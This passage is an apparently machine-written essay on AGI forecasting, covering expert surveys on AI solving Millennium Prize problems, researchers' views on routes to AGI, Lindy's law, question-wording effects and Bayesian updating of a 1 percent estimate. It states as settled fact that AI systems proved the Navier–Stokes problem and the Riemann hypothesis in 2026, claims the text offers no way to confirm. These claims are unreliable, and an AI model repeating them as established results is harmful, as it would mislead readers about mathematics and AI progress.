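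In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a probability of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave 95 percent or more, and another tenth gave 10 percent or less.

Most who gave high probabilities thought that somewhat better LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and with human collaborators. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the current LLM paradigm fundamentally could not do such work. Some called for "entirely new architectures", and several mentioned neuro-symbolic systems. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

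OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the survey closed, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The optimists had described the second project almost exactly, with an LLM, Lean and a human expert. The need for a human expert doesn't justify the low forecasts, because the question asked only for substantial help. A pessimist could object that Lean is a symbolic system, although it was an existing tool, and that the companies may have changed their models' architecture without disclosing it.

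The forecasts for 2027 were more sensible than they now look. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The longest forecasts are therefore the fairest test, because they left plenty of time for Clay to accept a solution. A quarter of the experts still gave less than 30 percent in those forecasts.

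Other forecasters were also too cautious. In November 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, on a question posted by isinlor (2020). A stricter question from Metaculus (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, 17 forecasters had answered it, and their median forecast for this was December 2035. Williams reports that even after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

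AI's progress in mathematics had changed at least one forecaster's mind even before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, had suspected that LLMs were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that this was "clearly no longer the case", since LLMs were solving important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the matter, but he was also reversing doubts he had published himself.

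The panel's experts concluded from how LLMs work that a certain kind of creativity was beyond them, and were proved wrong within about a year. Their low forecasts therefore cast more doubt on this way of arguing than on any date for AGI. Krishna's remark that LLMs are "statistical in nature" is an argument of the same type.

### What prominent researchers expect

Surveys rarely ask which route people expect to lead to AGI, but individual researchers and executives have often discussed it. The statements in the table come from interviews and public talks, except for Amodei's date and LeCun's view of scaling, which appear in Fortune (2025).

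| Person | When | Route to AGI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By March 2025 | Continued progress of the present kind | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Early 2025 | Scaling LLMs will not be enough | A new type of architecture within three to five years |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly at OpenAI | October 2025 | Continual learning and other gaps need work but look solvable | About a decade |
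| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Research must find a way to generalise as well as people do | 5 to 20 years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Scaling, perhaps with one or two more breakthroughs | 50% by 2030 |

Four of the five think that something is or may be missing, so their views on the route to AGI are closer to Krishna's than one might expect from the public argument. However, none of them shares his diagnosis that LLMs lack established knowledge, and they are fairly optimistic that researchers will find what is missing within a decade or two.

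How far they disagree with his number depends on whether extending existing methods, for example to achieve the continual learning that Karpathy expects, would count as a new technology. All five statements also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

### Whether a missing invention means a long wait

Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion that AGI must be far away if it needs a new invention in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He asks how large the invention would have to be and how often inventions of that size appear.

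Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule, if a technology has gone *a* years without a successor, the chance that it will go at least *t* more is

a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25 percent after about five years. Someone who is sure that AGI needs another invention on either scale should therefore still take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

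Alexander considers two objections. The first is that later inventions may be harder to find than earlier ones. He thinks the growing number of researchers makes up for this, and that AI may soon speed up the search. The second is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He answers that most of that time went into building larger models, and that the computing power for a successor already exists. He adds that laboratories have little reason to abandon LLMs while scaling still improves them, but would turn to the many alternatives researchers have already proposed if scaling stopped working.

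His own list of milestones shows how uncertain the rule is. It dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, to 1967. In 1976 the perceptron was nine years old, the same age as the transformer in 2026, and Lindy's law would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1985. The next milestone on the list, modern deep learning, came 34 years after 1976. The formula gives a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long, so this history is compatible with the rule but gives no reason to rely on its median.

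The best objection to Alexander's rule is that it estimates when an important invention will arrive, not whether it will be the one AGI needs. The rule gives a 53 percent chance of an advance as important as the transformer within ten years. If such an advance has a one in three chance of supplying what is missing, the chance that the first one arrives within ten years and supplies it is about 18 percent.

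A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten explains why an invention might not be enough. A new design might learn continually but need 100 times as many examples as a person. If an employee can learn a task from 5 to 10 demonstrations, the system would need 500 to 1,000, which no employer would accept. AGI would then require a further advance in learning from few examples, the weakness Sutskever considers most important.

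None of this contradicts Krishna's estimate, because the estimate excludes new inventions and he expects another technology to emerge. But it is a reason not to treat his estimate as a forecast that AGI is remote.

### How the wording changes the number

Small differences in how a question is asked can change the answer far more than new evidence does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was about 5 percent. When they answered with odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million. The examples may have lowered the answers, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, few people can tell 1 percent from 0.001 percent by intuition, and Krishna gave his figure during a conversation, so he may have meant "0 to 1 percent" as a way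 of saying "almost certainly not".

Professional researchers are susceptible too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, since occupations consist of tasks, but they were 69 years apart.

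The institute's panel had a subtler problem. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, the closest of three scenarios to what some AI executives predict. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert would answer 23 if they were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it, or if they saw a 23 percent chance that everybody would and a 77 percent chance that nobody would. The institute corrected its description after critics pointed this out.

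Krishna's estimate has a further ambiguity because it gives no deadline. Suppose known technologies had only a 1 percent chance of reaching AGI in each year. Over fifty years the total would be

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 percent

To keep the fifty-year total below 1 percent, the chance in an average year would have to be below 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. A 1 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a 1 percent chance ever are therefore very different claims. The second claim may also be impossible to check, because if a new invention produces AGI in 2040, nobody will know whether the technologies of 2025 would have produced it by 2060.

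### Incentives

Predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on computing, as Fortune points out. LeCun and Sutskever can benefit from doubts about LLMs, since both have raised money for companies whose appeal depends on LLMs not being enough. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI's respondents, also have reason to hope that ideas will matter more than scale, because they can't afford to train the largest models.

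IBM's Francesca Rossi led the AAAI survey as the association's president, and Brodsky, writing for IBM, used it to introduce the company's own work on hybrid systems. IBM's chief executive and the survey are therefore not entirely independent sources, though this is no reason to think that anyone distorted the results.

A speaker's incentive to make a claim weakens the claim as evidence, but doesn't make the opposite more likely. If an executive would predict AGI within a few years whether or not it was close, the prediction isn't evidence either way. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence, such as Tworek's doubts about the reinforcement learning he had worked on, or de Neufville's admission that he had underestimated LLMs.

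### How a chance of one percent can arise

The following calculations use illustrative inputs, not measurements, to show what a person would have to believe to estimate a probability of 1 percent and keep that estimate.

An easy way to reach a very low number is to list everything that AGI needs. Suppose present systems lack five abilities, such as continual learning and reliability on long tasks, and known methods have a 40 percent chance of supplying each one. If the five chances are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

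0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1 percent

Each step looks moderate, even generous, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the five abilities are independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the joint chance would be 40 percent.

The truth is probably in between, because the same causes affect several abilities at once. Imagine a one in three chance that present learning methods turn out to be very general, in which case each ability has a 90 percent chance. Otherwise each has a 15 percent chance. The overall chance for any one ability is still 40 percent, but the chance of getting all five is now about 20 percent:

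1/3 × 0.9^5 + 2/3 × 0.15^5 ≈ 0.20

Scores on several of the abilities measured by Hendrycks and colleagues rose sharply over the same two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which suggests a common cause. However, the ability to store memories did not improve along with them, which is evidence against one.

The election forecaster Nate Silver made the mistake of multiplying in this way in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which came to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. The stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first seemed.

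Another route to a low number is to trust a single argument that known technologies can't work. The total then has to include the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(AGI) = P(argument right) × P(AGI if right) + P(argument wrong) × P(AGI if wrong)

Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in the argument and would otherwise give known technologies a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI. Even if the argument would rule that out completely if correct, the probability of AGI is still 5 percent of 40 percent, or 2 percent. Getting down to 1 percent takes 97.5 percent confidence. That is a lot of confidence to have in an argument about what LLMs fundamentally can't do, given how the argument about the Millennium problems turned out.

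### How much the evidence of 2026 should move it

A person who had good reasons for 1 percent in October 2025 still has to take account of what has happened since. The standard method, Bayes' rule, works with odds. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, and

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if known technologies suffice ÷ chance of the evidence if they don't)

| How likely the evidence is if known technologies suffice, compared with if they don't | New probability, starting from 1% |
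|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.5% |
| Equally likely | 1% |
| Ten times as likely | 9% |
| A hundred times as likely | 50% |

Which row applies depends on why the person doubted AGI. Some experts gave a 95 percent chance of an AI contribution to a Millennium problem by 2040, while others gave 10 percent, a difference of a factor of 9.5. Someone who doubted AGI for the same reasons as the experts who gave 10 percent should therefore update by roughly a factor of ten. Someone who always expected LLMs to master mathematics but never to learn on the job has seen little to change that view, so their factor is close to one. Krishna said he was doubtful because nobody knows how to infuse knowledge into models. Claude's use of fifty years of number theory bears directly on that reason, so Krishna's estimate should probably move more than LeCun's.

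Similar models, trained in similar ways, produced the results on the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI's October proofs, so anyone who had seen one would have been less surprised by the next. Multiplying the odds by ten for each would therefore be wrong. The estimate should also include contrary evidence. If deployed systems' lack of lasting memory were twice as likely in a world where known technologies fall short as in one where they suffice, it would halve the odds. Combined with a single factor of ten, that would raise 1 percent to about 5 percent.

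Krishna's range goes down to 0 percent. A person who gives exactly 0 percent has decided in advance that no evidence could change the estimate, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero.

### What would justify staying at one percent

The most convincing reason for a probability as low as one percent would be a demonstration that AGI needs some ability that every known method fails to provide, even with large amounts of data and computing power. Continual learning is the obvious candidate. Nobody has succeeded at it yet, but the published experiments are small, so they don't show that large attempts fail. Several serious attempts that failed at the scale of a leading model would be much stronger evidence.

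One percent could also be a reasonable estimate for a narrower claim. It is easy to defend as the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 if AGI must be able to do plumbing and nursing. It is also defensible if "known technologies" means the exact designs of autumn 2025 and every later improvement counts as new. On that definition, though, the probability would be low mainly because laboratories keep changing their models, so it would be very little evidence about whether LLMs are a dead end.

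Finally, a very good forecasting record could make an estimate more credible even if it came without an argument. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 1 percent chance should happen about once in a hundred times, so checking this takes hundreds of settled predictions. Superforecasters have such records for elections and wars, but nobody has one for predictions about what a whole technology will never do, because too few of those have been settled.
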